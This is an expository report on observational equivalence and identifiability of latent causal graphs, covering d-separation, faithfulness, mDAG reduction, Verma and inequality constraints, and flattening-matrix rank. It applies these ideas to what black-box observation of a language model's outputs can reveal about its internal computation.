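# Observational Equivalence of Latent Graphs, and What a Language Model's Behaviour Can Reveal About Its Internal Structure

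## Latent graphs, observable behaviour and the question of identifiability

Different hidden structures can produce exactly the same observable data, and when they do, collecting more of that data will not distinguish them. Statisticians call this the problem of identifiability and have studied it extensively for graphs in which some variables are unobserved. It also arises with language models, whose outputs anyone can collect but whose inner workings most users never see.

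Exclusive-or, or XOR, is about the smallest case. It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it, here called the not-both procedure, is to work out "A or B" and "A and B", and return 1 if the first holds and the second doesn't. Another way, here called the two-case procedure, is to work out "A without B" and "B without A", and return 1 if either holds.

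| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | Output of both procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two procedures give the same output on all four inputs, so no one can tell them apart by setting A and B and reading the output. Reading the intermediate steps does distinguish them, but only when B is 1. When A is 1 and B is 0, for example, both procedures pass through the values 1 and 0.

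More than two procedures can also produce the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed the 56 formulas for XOR that nest "and", "or" and "not" up to three levels deep. A small network they trained on XOR fit more than one of these formulas at once.

### Graphs and the independencies they imply

A directed graph is a set of variables with arrows between some of them. If no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. An arrow from X to Y makes X a parent of Y and Y a child of X. The descendants of X are all the variables reachable from X by following arrows. On the causal reading, an arrow from X to Y means that X influences Y directly, without going through any other variable in the graph.

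Judea Pearl's textbook chapter *Introduction to Probabilities Graphs and Causal Models* uses an example with five variables. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. A joint distribution over these variables gives a probability to every combination of their values. It factorises along the graph if it is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents only:

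P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

With four seasons and four yes-or-no variables, the full table has 64 entries, so 63 free numbers. The factorised version needs 17.

The saving comes from the missing arrows, and each missing arrow implies a conditional independence in the data. No arrow runs from season to slipperiness, so once we know whether the pavement is wet, knowing the season doesn't help predict whether it is slippery. The general rule for reading these independencies off a graph is d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). It works path by path, where a path can run with or against the arrows, and it depends on how the arrows meet at the variables between the two ends.

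- In a chain (rain → wet → slippery), the two ends are dependent, and they become independent once one knows the middle variable.
- In a fork (rain ← season → sprinkler), the same thing happens. Rain and sprinkler go together over the year, and within a single season they don't.
- In a collider (rain → wet ← sprinkler), it is the other way round. Within one season, rain and sprinkler are independent, but on learning that the pavement is wet they become dependent, since ruling out rain makes the sprinkler likelier. Learning that the pavement is slippery has the same effect, because slipperiness is a descendant of wetness.

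A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider where neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them. X and Y are then independent given Z in every distribution that factorises along the graph. If some path stays open, X and Y are dependent given Z in almost all such distributions.

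Different DAGs can imply the same independencies. Verma and Pearl (1990) worked through the three-variable case in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*. The graphs a → b → c, a ← b ← c and a ← b → c all imply that a and c are independent given b, and nothing else. Bayes' rule converts the parameters of one into those of another, because P(a)P(b | a) and P(b)P(a | b) both equal P(a, b). The collider a → b ← c is not equivalent to these graphs, because it makes a and c independent as long as b is unknown. In general, two DAGs over fully observed variables are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two parents are not linked. Equivalent DAGs form a Markov equivalence class. In the sprinkler graph, reversing the arrow between season and rain gives a graph that fits all the same distributions. Reversing the arrow from wet to slippery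 does not, because it creates a new collider.

An equivalence class is relative to some kind of evidence, and it gets bigger with less evidence. Without further assumptions, observational data can identify a DAG only up to its Markov equivalence class, and even that can take many independence tests. In *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) consider a group of s variables, all linked to one another, where the class leaves the direction of every link open. They prove that any collection of fewer than 2^s − s − 1 independence tests fits some other class equally well, so ten such variables require at least 1,013 tests.

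### Faithfulness

Inferring the graph from the data requires another assumption, faithfulness, which holds that the independencies in the data come from d-separation in the graph and not from a coincidence of parameter values. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, give the example of a thermostat. Opening a window lets in cold air but also causes the thermostat to turn up the heating. If the two effects cancel exactly, the room's temperature is independent of the window, even though two paths of arrows connect them in the graph. Such data also fit a graph in which the window and the temperature are separate causes of the heating, and an analyst who assumed faithfulness would wrongly infer that graph.

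XOR breaks faithfulness too. Let A and B be fair coin tosses and C their XOR. Whatever A is, C is 1 half the time, so C is independent of A, and by the same argument of B. Each pair is independent, while any two of the variables determine the third. The data are symmetric in the three variables, so they can't show which one was computed from the other two. The analyst can still detect the violation of faithfulness, because no DAG has exactly this pattern of independencies. *Causal Models* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that violations are often detectable in this way, though the thermostat example shows that they aren't always. The pairwise independence also requires the coins to be exactly fair. If each comes up 1 with probability 0.6, then C is 1 with probability 0.6 when A is 0 and with probability 0.4 when A is 1.

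Boeken and colleagues prove that, among the distributions that factorise along a given DAG, every unfaithful one has faithful distributions arbitrarily close to it, while no faithful one has unfaithful distributions arbitrarily close to it. An older theorem shows that, for discrete variables, parameters drawn at random give a faithful distribution with probability one. These results are reassuring about unfaithfulness that would arise by accident. They are less reassuring about designed systems, because their parameters are not random draws and the design may require the cancellation that makes a distribution unfaithful, as it does in a thermostat.

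### Latent variables and identifiability

In the graphs so far, every variable was observed, meaning its values appear in the data. A latent variable's values never appear in the data, and a latent graph is a DAG with both observed and latent variables. Latent variables add a good deal of ambiguity, even with only two observed variables. In *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024) consider a population in which people who take a drug recover more often. The drug may work, or some unrecorded factor may make people more likely both to take the drug and to recover. The graph for either explanation can produce any joint distribution of the two observed variables.

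Two latent graphs are observationally equivalent when they can produce the same set of distributions over the observed variables across all possible parameter values. Sharing a single distribution is not enough, since every DAG can produce the one in which all its variables are independent. Interventions provide a different kind of evidence because they set a variable to a chosen value from outside, which cuts the arrows leading into it. A randomised trial does this when it assigns the drug by lot, so it can distinguish the drug's effect from the influence of an unrecorded factor. Some latent graphs remain indistinguishable even under every intervention on the observed variables. Ansanelli and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the graphs reduce to the same marginalised DAG, or mDAG.

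A set of candidates is identifiable if the map from each candidate to the distribution it would produce over the observed variables is one-to-one, meaning that no two candidates produce the same distribution. The definition assumes an observer who knows the exact distribution, as if from unlimited data, so a larger sample can't make unidentifiable candidates identifiable.

The candidates can be graphs, or they can be settings of the numbers on one fixed graph, and it is easy to have either kind of identifiability without the other. If a → b → c is the known graph and all three variables are observed, its parameters are just conditional frequencies in the table. The graph itself is not identifiable, because two others fit equally well. For the opposite case, fix a graph in which a latent variable H with two states is the parent of two observed yes-or-no variables. This has five parameters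 (one for H, two for each child), and the table of the two children has three free numbers, so infinitely many settings give the same table. With a third child there are seven parameters and seven free numbers, and Allman, Rhodes and colleagues (2014), in *Parameter Identifiability of Discrete Bayesian Networks with Hidden Variables*, describe a procedure that recovers the parameters from the table for all but exceptional settings. (How many states H has is a separate matter, which leaves its trace in the rank of the table after flattening, that is, after rearranging it into a matrix.)

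Here "recovers" means "recovers up to relabelling", because the data don't determine which state of H is "state 0". Swapping the names of the two states, and moving the probabilities with them, leaves the table of observed variables unchanged. A latent variable with r states can be labelled in r! ways, all describing the same situation, so people usually ignore the difference.

Sometimes the distribution of the observed variables leaves more undetermined than the labels of the latent states. Allman and colleagues examined the networks in which one binary latent variable is a parent of up to four binary observed variables. Relabelling alone would make the map from parameters to observed distributions two-to-one, but for some of these networks it was four-to-one. For one of those, they constructed an observed distribution that is compatible with two different strengths for the effect of one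 observed variable on another.

### What an outsider can record of a language model

Viewed from outside, a language model maps a prompt to a probability distribution over the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To write a longer text, the software draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) therefore defines the whole system as a function from prompts to distributions over finite strings, so two calls with the same prompt can return different text.

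The model computes the distribution from a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities, giving token i the probability exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged.

Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs, but some kinds of output give more information than others. The least informative is sampled text, where each call yields one draw. An observer can estimate token probabilities by repeating the call and counting the results, as *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) does. This works poorly for rare tokens, because a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will most likely not appear in a thousand draws.

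Some providers also return token probabilities, usually for only the few most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, return between 5 and 20 log probabilities per token. Users can only guess the probabilities of tokens below the cut-off. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) used the probabilities of the digits 0 to 5. When a digit was missing from OpenAI's list of twenty tokens, the study assigned it the smallest probability on the list, although the true probability could be anything up to that value.

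Full logits, the richest grade, give a score for every token in the vocabulary after any prompt. Complete log probabilities are nearly as good, since they differ from the logits by one unknown constant per prompt. Researchers mostly get this grade by running an open-weight model on their own machines. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), some commercial services offer a short list of probabilities and others offer none.

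Even when a service returns log probabilities, they vary when the same prompt is repeated. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks in August 2025, and the log probabilities fluctuated around their averages. They attribute such fluctuations to other users' requests in the same batch and to differences in hardware and software.

An observer can also ask the model how it reached an answer. The reply may well be accurate, but it is sampled text like the model's other outputs. Somebody could build a device that computes XOR by the two-case procedure but prints "A or B, but not both" when asked how it works. An observer could not tell from the printout alone that the description doesn't match the procedure.

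### Three claims about two systems that behave alike

"These two systems behave the same" can stand for any of three claims.

1. Agreement on tested inputs: the outputs match on the inputs that somebody tried.
2. Functional equivalence: the two systems give the same output distribution on every possible input.
3. Same mechanism: they compute the same intermediate quantities, and each quantity depends on the others in the same way, up to relabelling.

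Procedures with the same mechanism are functionally equivalent, and functionally equivalent procedures agree on any test. Neither converse holds. Plain "or" agrees with XOR on three of the four inputs, so a test that leaves out A = B = 1 cannot distinguish them. The not-both and two-case procedures are functionally equivalent but have different mechanisms.

Four trials are enough to test whether two systems are functionally equivalent on XOR. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 prompts of exactly ten tokens, so testing every input is infeasible for language models, and establishing equivalence would require an argument about how the systems work. Refuting equivalence is far easier, because one reliable difference is enough. Chauvin and colleagues define two services as equivalent only if their response distributions match on all prompts, but their test sends a one-token prompt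 and can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. If the test finds no difference, the services may still not be equivalent.

Knowing that two models are very close on average does not help much either. *Position* (2024), a paper on generalisation in language models, takes a model capable of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and constructs another that lacks this ability. The average divergence between their distributions can be as small as one likes, because the models differ on sequences too improbable to affect the average noticeably.

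Real networks can compute the same function without sharing a mechanism. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proves that for every recurrent network, meaning one whose units feed back into each other, there is a feed-forward network, which has no feedback, with the same input-output behaviour over any chosen stretch of time.

### The source of the text and the wiring of the network

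For language models, "hidden structure" can refer either to the latent variables of the process that generated the training text, such as the writers' topics and intentions, or to the intermediate quantities in the network that imitates the text. An observer can learn something from a good imitation about the distribution of the text, and through it perhaps something about the process that generated it, but a good imitation does not show that the network contains a copy of that process.

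Suppose each line of a training corpus lists three binary digits in the order C, A, B, where A and B came from two fair coin tosses and C is their XOR. A model that has learned the corpus perfectly will write C at random, then A at random, and then work out B from the other two. B therefore depends on C and A in the model, although C depended on A and B in the process that generated the data. This is not an error, because by the chain rule of probability any joint distribution can be factored into a product in which each variable is conditional on those before it, whatever the order. So the order in which a model writes its tokens doesn't show the order in which the source produced the values. The corpus also doesn't determine whether the network computes B by the not-both procedure, the two-case procedure or a lookup table with four rows.

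A writer's intentions are latent because nobody recorded them, but a network's intermediate values are latent only to people with black-box access. Anyone with white-box access can see and change the weights and internal activations, so they can treat the intermediate values as observed variables and intervene on them.

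## When two latent graphs produce the same distributions

Whether two latent graphs are equivalent depends on what is assumed about their functions, noise terms and latent variables. The usual convention restricts these very little. Each variable is a function of its parents and its own noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another, but the functions can take any form, and a latent variable can take any number of values.

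Let M(G, c) be the set of distributions that a latent graph G can then produce over its observed variables, where c lists how many values each observed variable has. Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2025), in *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables*, define two relations between graphs with the same observed variables:

- G observationally dominates G′ if M(G, c) contains M(G′, c) for every c.
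- G and G′ are observationally equivalent if each dominates the other, so that M(G, c) = M(G′, c) for every c.

Proving equivalence therefore requires showing that the two sets are equal for every c, and a single c for which they differ disproves it. Adding an arrow to a graph never shrinks M(G, c), because a function need not depend on all of its inputs, so the graph with the extra arrow dominates the original. If a graph cannot produce some distribution, neither can any graph it dominates.

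Evans (2015), in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks*, gives a reason for leaving the latent variables unrestricted. Analysts usually have no grounds for assuming that an unknown latent variable has, say, two values, and such an assumption can rule out distributions that the graph allows.

### Two observed variables

The smallest case is the drug example, where either a direct effect or a hidden common cause could produce the same data. Suppose half of a population takes the drug, and 80% of those who take it recover, compared with 40% of those who don't. Then 40% of the population take it and recover, 10% take it and don't recover, 20% recover without it, and 30% neither take it nor recover.

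If the drug works directly, each person first takes it or doesn't, then recovers with probability 0.8 if they took it and 0.4 if they didn't. If a common cause produces the data instead, the latent variable can have four values with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, one for each combination of taking the drug or not and recovering or not. Each observed variable copies its part of the combination. The same construction works for a table of any size, because the latent variable can have one value per cell.

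A graph with both the arrow and the common cause can't produce any additional distributions, since either one alone can already produce every joint distribution of the two variables. Because the drug comes before the recovery, there are four possible graphs (no link, an arrow, a common cause, or both), and they form two equivalence classes. The graph with no link can produce only distributions in which the two variables are independent, while the other three can produce any joint distribution.

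If everyone is now given the drug, 80% recover when the drug works directly and there is no common cause. When there is only a common cause, the drug changes nothing and 60% recover, as before. With both, the recovery rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, because the people who would have taken the drug anyway still contribute 40 percentage points, and the observational data don't show how the other half would respond to it. A result of 70% would rule out both of the simpler graphs.

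### Reducing a latent graph to its mDAG

For larger graphs, Evans proves that three simplifications leave the set of observable distributions exactly as it was.

1. If a latent variable U has parents, draw an arrow from each parent of U to each child of U, then delete the arrows into U. The old U was a function of its parents and some noise. The children now see those parents directly and still share the noise through U, so each child can work out the old value of U for itself. The new graph can't do more than the old one either, because the old U could have passed on a full record of its parents' values along with its noise.
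2. If U has no parents and at most one child, delete it. Its randomness can become part of the child's own noise.
3. If U has no parents and all its children are also children of another parentless latent variable V, delete U. V can carry a pair of values, its own and the one that U had.

Steps 1 and 3 both rely on latent variables having room for as many values as they need.

Suppose a school records four things about each pupil: hours of tutoring, attendance, a maths mark and a physics mark. The graph also has three latent variables: home background, understanding, and luck in the maths exam. Tutoring and background influence understanding, which influences both marks. Background also influences attendance, and luck influences the maths mark. The table lists the children of each variable at each stage of the reduction.

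| Stage | Tutoring (observed) | Background | Understanding | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | understanding | understanding, attendance | maths, physics | maths |
| After replacing the arrows into understanding | maths, physics | maths, physics, attendance | maths, physics | maths |
| After dropping luck (one child) | maths, physics | maths, physics, attendance | maths, physics | – |
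| After dropping understanding | maths, physics | maths, physics, attendance | – | – |

In the original graph, tutoring affects the marks through a single variable, the pupil's understanding. In the reduced graph, it affects each mark directly. No amount of data on the four observed variables can distinguish the two graphs. A shared "understanding" need not make the two marks rise together, because an unrestricted latent variable can have separate components for maths and physics, and tutoring could raise one and lower the other.

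The only constraint that remains is that tutoring and attendance are independent. The reduced graph can produce any distribution that satisfies it, because background can hold both an attendance figure and a list of the two marks the pupil would get for each possible amount of tutoring.

When no further step applies, every remaining latent variable has no parents and at least two observed children, and no latent variable's children are all children of another latent variable. The only thing that still matters about a latent variable is which observed variables are its children. The marginalised DAG, or mDAG, therefore consists of the arrows between observed variables and a list of the groups that share a latent parent. In the school example, these are the two arrows from tutoring and the group {attendance, maths, physics}.

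Evans proves that latent graphs with the same mDAG are observationally equivalent, and that removing the latent variables in any order gives the same result. A given set of observed variables has infinitely many latent graphs but only finitely many mDAGs.

Different mDAGs can also be equivalent, as with the arrow and the common cause in the drug example. The same ambiguity appears inside larger graphs. In an instrumental-variable model, an instrument affects a treatment, the treatment affects an outcome, and a latent variable affects both treatment and outcome. We cannot determine from observational data whether the instrument causes the treatment or merely shares a hidden cause with it. In general, adding an arrow from x to y changes nothing observable if x belongs to at least one group, y belongs to every group that x belongs to, and all of x's observed parents are also parents of y. A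 latent variable that x and y share can then carry x's own noise as well, so x can be computed from y's other inputs.

### The constraints that remain

D-separation finds the independence of tutoring and attendance. Latent graphs can also imply two kinds of constraint that it misses.

The first kind is the Verma constraint, which Verma and Pearl introduced to computer science in 1990. Suppose each patient's sample goes to one of several laboratories. The laboratory influences the test result, because some laboratories report positives more readily than others. The result influences the treatment, which influences recovery. The severity of the illness is a latent variable that influences both the test result and recovery.

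The laboratory affects recovery only through the treatment, yet no choice of conditioning variables makes laboratory and recovery independent. The test result is a collider between laboratory and severity. Among patients with the same result and the same treatment, a positive from a laboratory that rarely reports positives suggests a more severe case, and so a worse chance of recovery. Even so, the following sum has to be the same for every laboratory:

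Σ P(result | laboratory) × P(recovery | laboratory, result, treatment), added up over the possible results.

The second factor is an average over severity, weighted by P(severity | laboratory, result). Multiplying by P(result | laboratory) and summing over results turns those weights into P(severity | laboratory), which equals P(severity) because the laboratory is unrelated to how ill its patients are. The sum therefore doesn't depend on the laboratory, and it equals the recovery rate we would see if everybody received the given treatment. Constraints of this type can nest inside one another, and the general family is called nested Markov constraints. According to Evans, when the observed variables are discrete, this family and the conditional independences together account for every equation that a latent graph imposes.

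The second kind consists of inequalities. For example, suppose three fair coin tosses A, B and C always agree. One latent variable shared by all three can produce this agreement, because each toss copies it. The agreement cannot arise from three latent variables that each reach only two of the tosses, with U reaching A and B, V reaching A and C, and W reaching B and C.

- Fix the value of U. A now depends only on V and noise, and B only on W and noise, so A and B are independent. Two independent variables can always agree only if they are constant, so the value of U alone determines A.
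- The same argument with C in place of B shows that the value of V alone determines A.
- U and V are independent, so A, being determined by each of them, is independent of itself. It must be a constant, which contradicts its being a coin toss.

Near-perfect agreement is impossible too. Evans proves a bound which implies that, with fair coins and only pairwise latent variables, some pair must disagree at least one time in twelve. Neither graph implies any conditional independence, so a method that looks only for independencies cannot distinguish them.

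This example is also why an mDAG lists groups of variables instead of joining them in pairs. Pearl and Verma had claimed that one can always assume each latent variable has exactly two children. That is correct for conditional independences, but the three coins show that it is wrong for distributions. Evans proves that no notation that links variables only in pairs can represent every case, however many types of link it has.

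Inequalities can reveal a missing arrow as well as a missing latent variable. In an example from Ansanelli and colleagues, A has arrows to both B and C, a latent bit U affects A and B, and a latent bit V affects A and C. Let A be the XOR of U and V. When A is 1, B and C are both 0. When A is 0, B copies U and C copies V. U and V are equal in that case, so B and C agree. The only combinations of (A, B, C) that occur are therefore (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

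Without the arrow from A to B, no choice of functions can produce exactly these three outcomes. B then depends only on U, if we count B's noise as part of U. Some value of U gives B = 1, and for that value the list allows only A = 0 and C = 1, whatever V is. So C equals 1 for every value of V when A is 0, and (0, 0, 0), which is on the list, can never occur. Here too, neither graph implies a conditional independence.

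### How many classes there are

Ansanelli and colleagues used arguments like these to sort the mDAGs for up to four observed variables into equivalence classes. They fixed the order of the observed variables, so that arrows run only from earlier variables to later ones. They justified this on the grounds that variables measured at definite moments have an order. Lasting conditions such as health and exercise may influence each other, so an acyclic graph would not suit them anyway.

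| Observed variables | mDAGs | Equivalence classes | Classes with inequality constraints | Classes that conditional independences single out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 72 | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 7,296 | 1,253 to 1,444 | at least 85.2% | 114 (under 10%) |

(For three variables the paper gives the last figure as ten. But it also lists six of the fifteen classes as having no conditional independences, which leaves nine.)

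Two different DAGs with the same order and no latent variables are never equivalent, so the fixed order removes the ambiguity between chains and forks. Two different mDAGs with no arrows are never equivalent either. The remaining ambiguity comes from allowing both arrows and latent variables.

The number of classes for four variables is between 1,253 and 1,444. Rules that prove equivalence merge the 7,296 mDAGs into 1,444 blocks, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound comes from finding distributions that one graph can produce and another can't. The largest known block contains 2,134 mDAGs that can produce any distribution over the four variables, so no observational data could count against them.

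Seven more mDAGs pass every feasible test with yes-or-no variables. Each test checks whether a graph can produce a given list of combinations of values. Four of the seven fail when one variable has three values, which shows why the definition of equivalence covers every c. The status of the other three is unknown.

The 85.2% figure comes from a theorem that a latent graph is free of inequality constraints exactly when it is equivalent to some DAG without latent variables. Four variables allow 185 classes of such DAGs, so at most 185 of at least 1,253 classes can be free of inequality constraints. The paper predicts that the share of classes with inequality constraints will keep rising with more variables, although three data points are weak evidence for a trend.

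The most common algorithms for inferring graphs from data use only conditional independences, which leave more than nine in ten classes unresolved when there are four observed variables. Inequalities would help only when the data violate them, since a distribution that satisfies the inequality separating two graphs may well fit both. The usual advice is then to prefer the graph that can produce fewer distributions, because it is easier to falsify. This is a sensible way to choose a hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the other graph is wrong.

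### What setting the observed variables adds

Interventions separate many graphs that observation cannot, including all four graphs for the drug example. Ansanelli and colleagues proved in 2024 that interventions separate two latent graphs exactly when the graphs have different mDAGs. This limit holds even for an experiment that records each observed variable's natural value and then passes a chosen value to its children instead. In a drug trial, this would mean asking people whether they would take the drug before assigning them the drug or a placebo.

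Weaker experiments are just as good for telling graphs apart. Researchers can set some of the variables and observe the rest, as long as they do this for every possible choice of variables to set. They also need only one value for each variable they set, so they could ask people to stop smoking without asking anyone to start.

Evans had come to a different conclusion, because he found two mDAGs that appeared indistinguishable under every such intervention. Both have an arrow from A to B. In the first, a single latent variable influences A, B and C, while in the second, three latent variables each influence a different pair. The second graph can reproduce the data from any one experiment on the first, but Ansanelli and colleagues point out that the same model must account for all the experiments together. Suppose A, B and C always agree without intervention, and B and C still agree after someone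 sets A. The single latent variable in the first graph can explain both results. In the second graph, the three can always agree only if B copies A, so B and C would no longer always agree after someone set A.

The theorem assumes that every case has the same chance of entering the data. This is often false, for example when a study includes only people ill enough to go to hospital. Selecting cases this way amounts to conditioning on a collider, so it can make unconnected variables dependent. Carey and co-authors extended the analysis to selection effects in 2025.

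### A network with a prompt and an output

The reductions apply to any latent graph, including the graph of a neural network's computation. The argument below is this report's own derivation from Evans's lemmas, which he did not write with neural networks in mind.

Let X be the prompt, let Y be a single output such as the next token, and treat every hidden unit as a latent variable. The tester chooses X, and Ansanelli and colleagues show that one can treat such an input as an observed variable with no parents and compare the conditional distributions P(Y | X).

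Start with two hidden units, where X feeds H₁, H₁ feeds both H₂ and Y, and H₂ feeds Y.

1. H₁ has the parent X and the children H₂ and Y. Add arrows from X to H₂ and to Y, and delete the arrow from X to H₁.
2. H₂ now has the parents X and H₁, and its only child is Y. Both parents already have arrows to Y, so just delete the arrows into H₂.
3. H₁ and H₂ are now parentless, with Y as their only child. Delete both.

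This leaves X → Y. The result is the same with a billion hidden units in any arrangement. Once no hidden unit has a parent, hidden units can point only to observed variables. X has no parents, so each hidden unit can point only to Y, and step 2 of the reduction deletes them all.

The graph X → Y can produce every possible table P(Y | X). Collapsing a latent graph to X → Y therefore leaves no constraint that an observer could test, and no pattern of behaviour could favour one internal arrangement over another. With unlimited time, an observer could learn the whole table and determine whether two networks are functionally equivalent, but would still learn nothing about the graph between X and Y.

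Splitting the prompt into tokens X₁ to Xₙ reveals slightly more about the network. The graph then has one arrow into Y from each token that has some route to it, so it shows which tokens can affect Y. The two procedures for XOR from the previous section and the four-row lookup table still can't be told apart, because all three reduce to A → Y ← B. The graph also doesn't show how the tokens combine. One network might merge X₁ with X₂ before bringing in X₃, and another might start with X₂ and X₃, but both reduce to the same three arrows.

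A tester can find out whether a token matters by changing it while holding the others fixed. Holding them fixed is necessary because effects can otherwise average out. If Y is A XOR B and B is a fair coin toss, changing A leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, even though it changes Y for either fixed value of B. One reliable difference proves a route from the token to Y. Finding no difference on the prompts tested proves much less, since the token may matter on other prompts or the effects of two routes may cancel.

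Generated text is more complicated because there are several output tokens, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, and the software feeds each one back as input. If the network recomputes its hidden units from the text so far at every step, each hidden unit leads to just one new token, so the reduction deletes the unit as before. The resulting graph has arrows from the prompt to every generated token and from each generated token to all later ones. By the chain rule, it can produce any distribution over replies.

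Many implementations save time by storing hidden values computed for earlier tokens. A stored value can influence several later tokens, in which case the three steps alone would leave a latent variable that those tokens share. In an ordinary language model, the prompt and the tokens so far determine the stored values. Once the arrows from that text are in place, the leftover latent variable is constant, so we can remove it too. This removal relies on the mechanism computing the stored values deterministically from the text, which the lemmas don't assume.

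A system with a source of randomness that persists from token to token would be different. Consider two programs that reply with either AA or BB, each half the time. One picks the first letter at random and then copies it. The other tosses a hidden coin before it starts writing and uses the result for both letters. No number of replies would be enough to tell them apart. But if a tester changes the first letter to B and lets the program continue, the copying program always writes B next, while the coin program writes A half the time. This is the drug example again, with the first letter as the drug and the second as the recovery. So with several outputs, experiments on the text can reveal that something hidden links them, but not how the system computes it.

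The collapse also depends on the hidden units staying hidden, because the reduction deletes only latent variables, and a unit that someone can read and set is an observed one. It also assumes no restrictions on the units' values or functions. Real hidden units hold numbers of limited precision, and each applies a fixed type of formula to its inputs, so a given network cannot produce every table P(Y | X). For example, if the prompt could influence Y only through one hidden unit with two values, every output distribution would be a mixture of the same two distributions. The output distributions for as few as three prompts could rule out such a bottleneck.

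## How the rank of a flattened probability table reveals a hidden variable

Evans's reduction relies on latent variables that can take any number of values, but analysts sometimes have reason to assume only a few. For example, a disease is present or absent, and a position in a DNA sequence holds one of four bases. A latent variable with only a few values produces a mixture of a few patterns, and analysts who know the joint distribution of the observed variables can check for this by computing the rank of a matrix.

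### Why few hidden values mean low rank

Flattening the joint probability table of several observed variables means dividing the variables into two groups, A and B, and rewriting the table as a matrix, called A|B. The matrix has a row for each combination of values in A, a column for each combination in B, and the joint probability in each cell. Snyman, Fox and Bryant (2021), in *Parsimony and the rank of a flattening matrix*, write out the flattenings 12|34 and 13|24 for four two-valued variables. Both are 4 × 4 matrices containing the same 16 probabilities, but in different positions, so their ranks can differ.

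In a product table, each row and each column has a number, and every cell is its row's number times its column's number. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of product tables that add up to it. If A and B are independent, P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b), so the flattening is a product table and has rank 1.

Now suppose that a latent variable H with r values d-separates A from B. The two groups are independent given H, so

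P(a, b) = Σ P(h) × P(a | h) × P(b | h), added up over the r values of H.

For any fixed h, this term is a product table, since P(h) × P(a | h) depends only on the row and P(b | h) only on the column. The flattening is a sum of r such tables, so its rank is at most r. This bound holds however H influences the observed variables. H can also stand for several variables together, with r counting their joint values.

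The rank of a matrix cannot exceed its number of rows or columns, so the bound is informative only when the matrix has more than r rows and more than r columns.

### Four noisy copies of two hidden coins

Let H1 and H2 be hidden fair coins that agree with probability 0.9. X1 and X2 are noisy copies of H1, while X3 and X4 are noisy copies of H2. Each copy is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others. An observer sees only the four copies and wants to know which ones copy the same coin.

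The calculation is easiest with heads coded as +1 and tails as −1. The correlation between two fair coins is then the average of their product, which equals the probability that they agree minus the probability that they differ. This is 0.8 for H1 and H2, and 0.6 for a copy and its original. The other averages follow:

- Two copies of the same coin have correlation 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
- Two copies of different coins have correlation 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.288.
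- The product of all four copies averages 0.6⁴ = 0.1296. H1 and H2 each enter this product twice, and their squares are always 1.

The average of a single copy, or of the product of any three, is zero, because heads and tails are interchangeable. Together these averages determine the whole table:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = (1/16) × [1 + 0.36(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄) + 0.288(x₁x₃ + x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ + x₂x₄) + 0.1296 x₁x₂x₃x₄]

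Four heads, for example, have probability (1 + 0.72 + 1.152 + 0.1296)/16 = 0.1876. Here is the flattening 12|34, with the values of X1 and X2 at the left and those of X3 and X4 along the top:

| X1, X2 | + + | + − | − + | − − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + | 0.1876 | 0.0544 | 0.0544 | 0.0436 |
| + − | 0.0544 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 | 0.0544 |
| − + | 0.0544 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 | 0.0544 |
| − − | 0.0436 | 0.0544 | 0.0544 | 0.1876 |

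The two middle rows are identical, and each is 4/17 of the sum of the top and bottom rows. Only two rows are linearly independent, so the rank is 2. The bound requires this because either H1 or H2 alone separates {X1, X2} from {X3, X4}.

In the flattening 13|24, the values of X1 and X3 are at the left and those of X2 and X4 along the top:

| X1, X3 | + + | + − | − + | − − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + | 0.1876 | 0.0544 | 0.0544 | 0.0256 |
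| + − | 0.0544 | 0.0436 | 0.0256 | 0.0544 |
| − + | 0.0544 | 0.0256 | 0.0436 | 0.0544 |
| − − | 0.0256 | 0.0544 | 0.0544 | 0.1876 |

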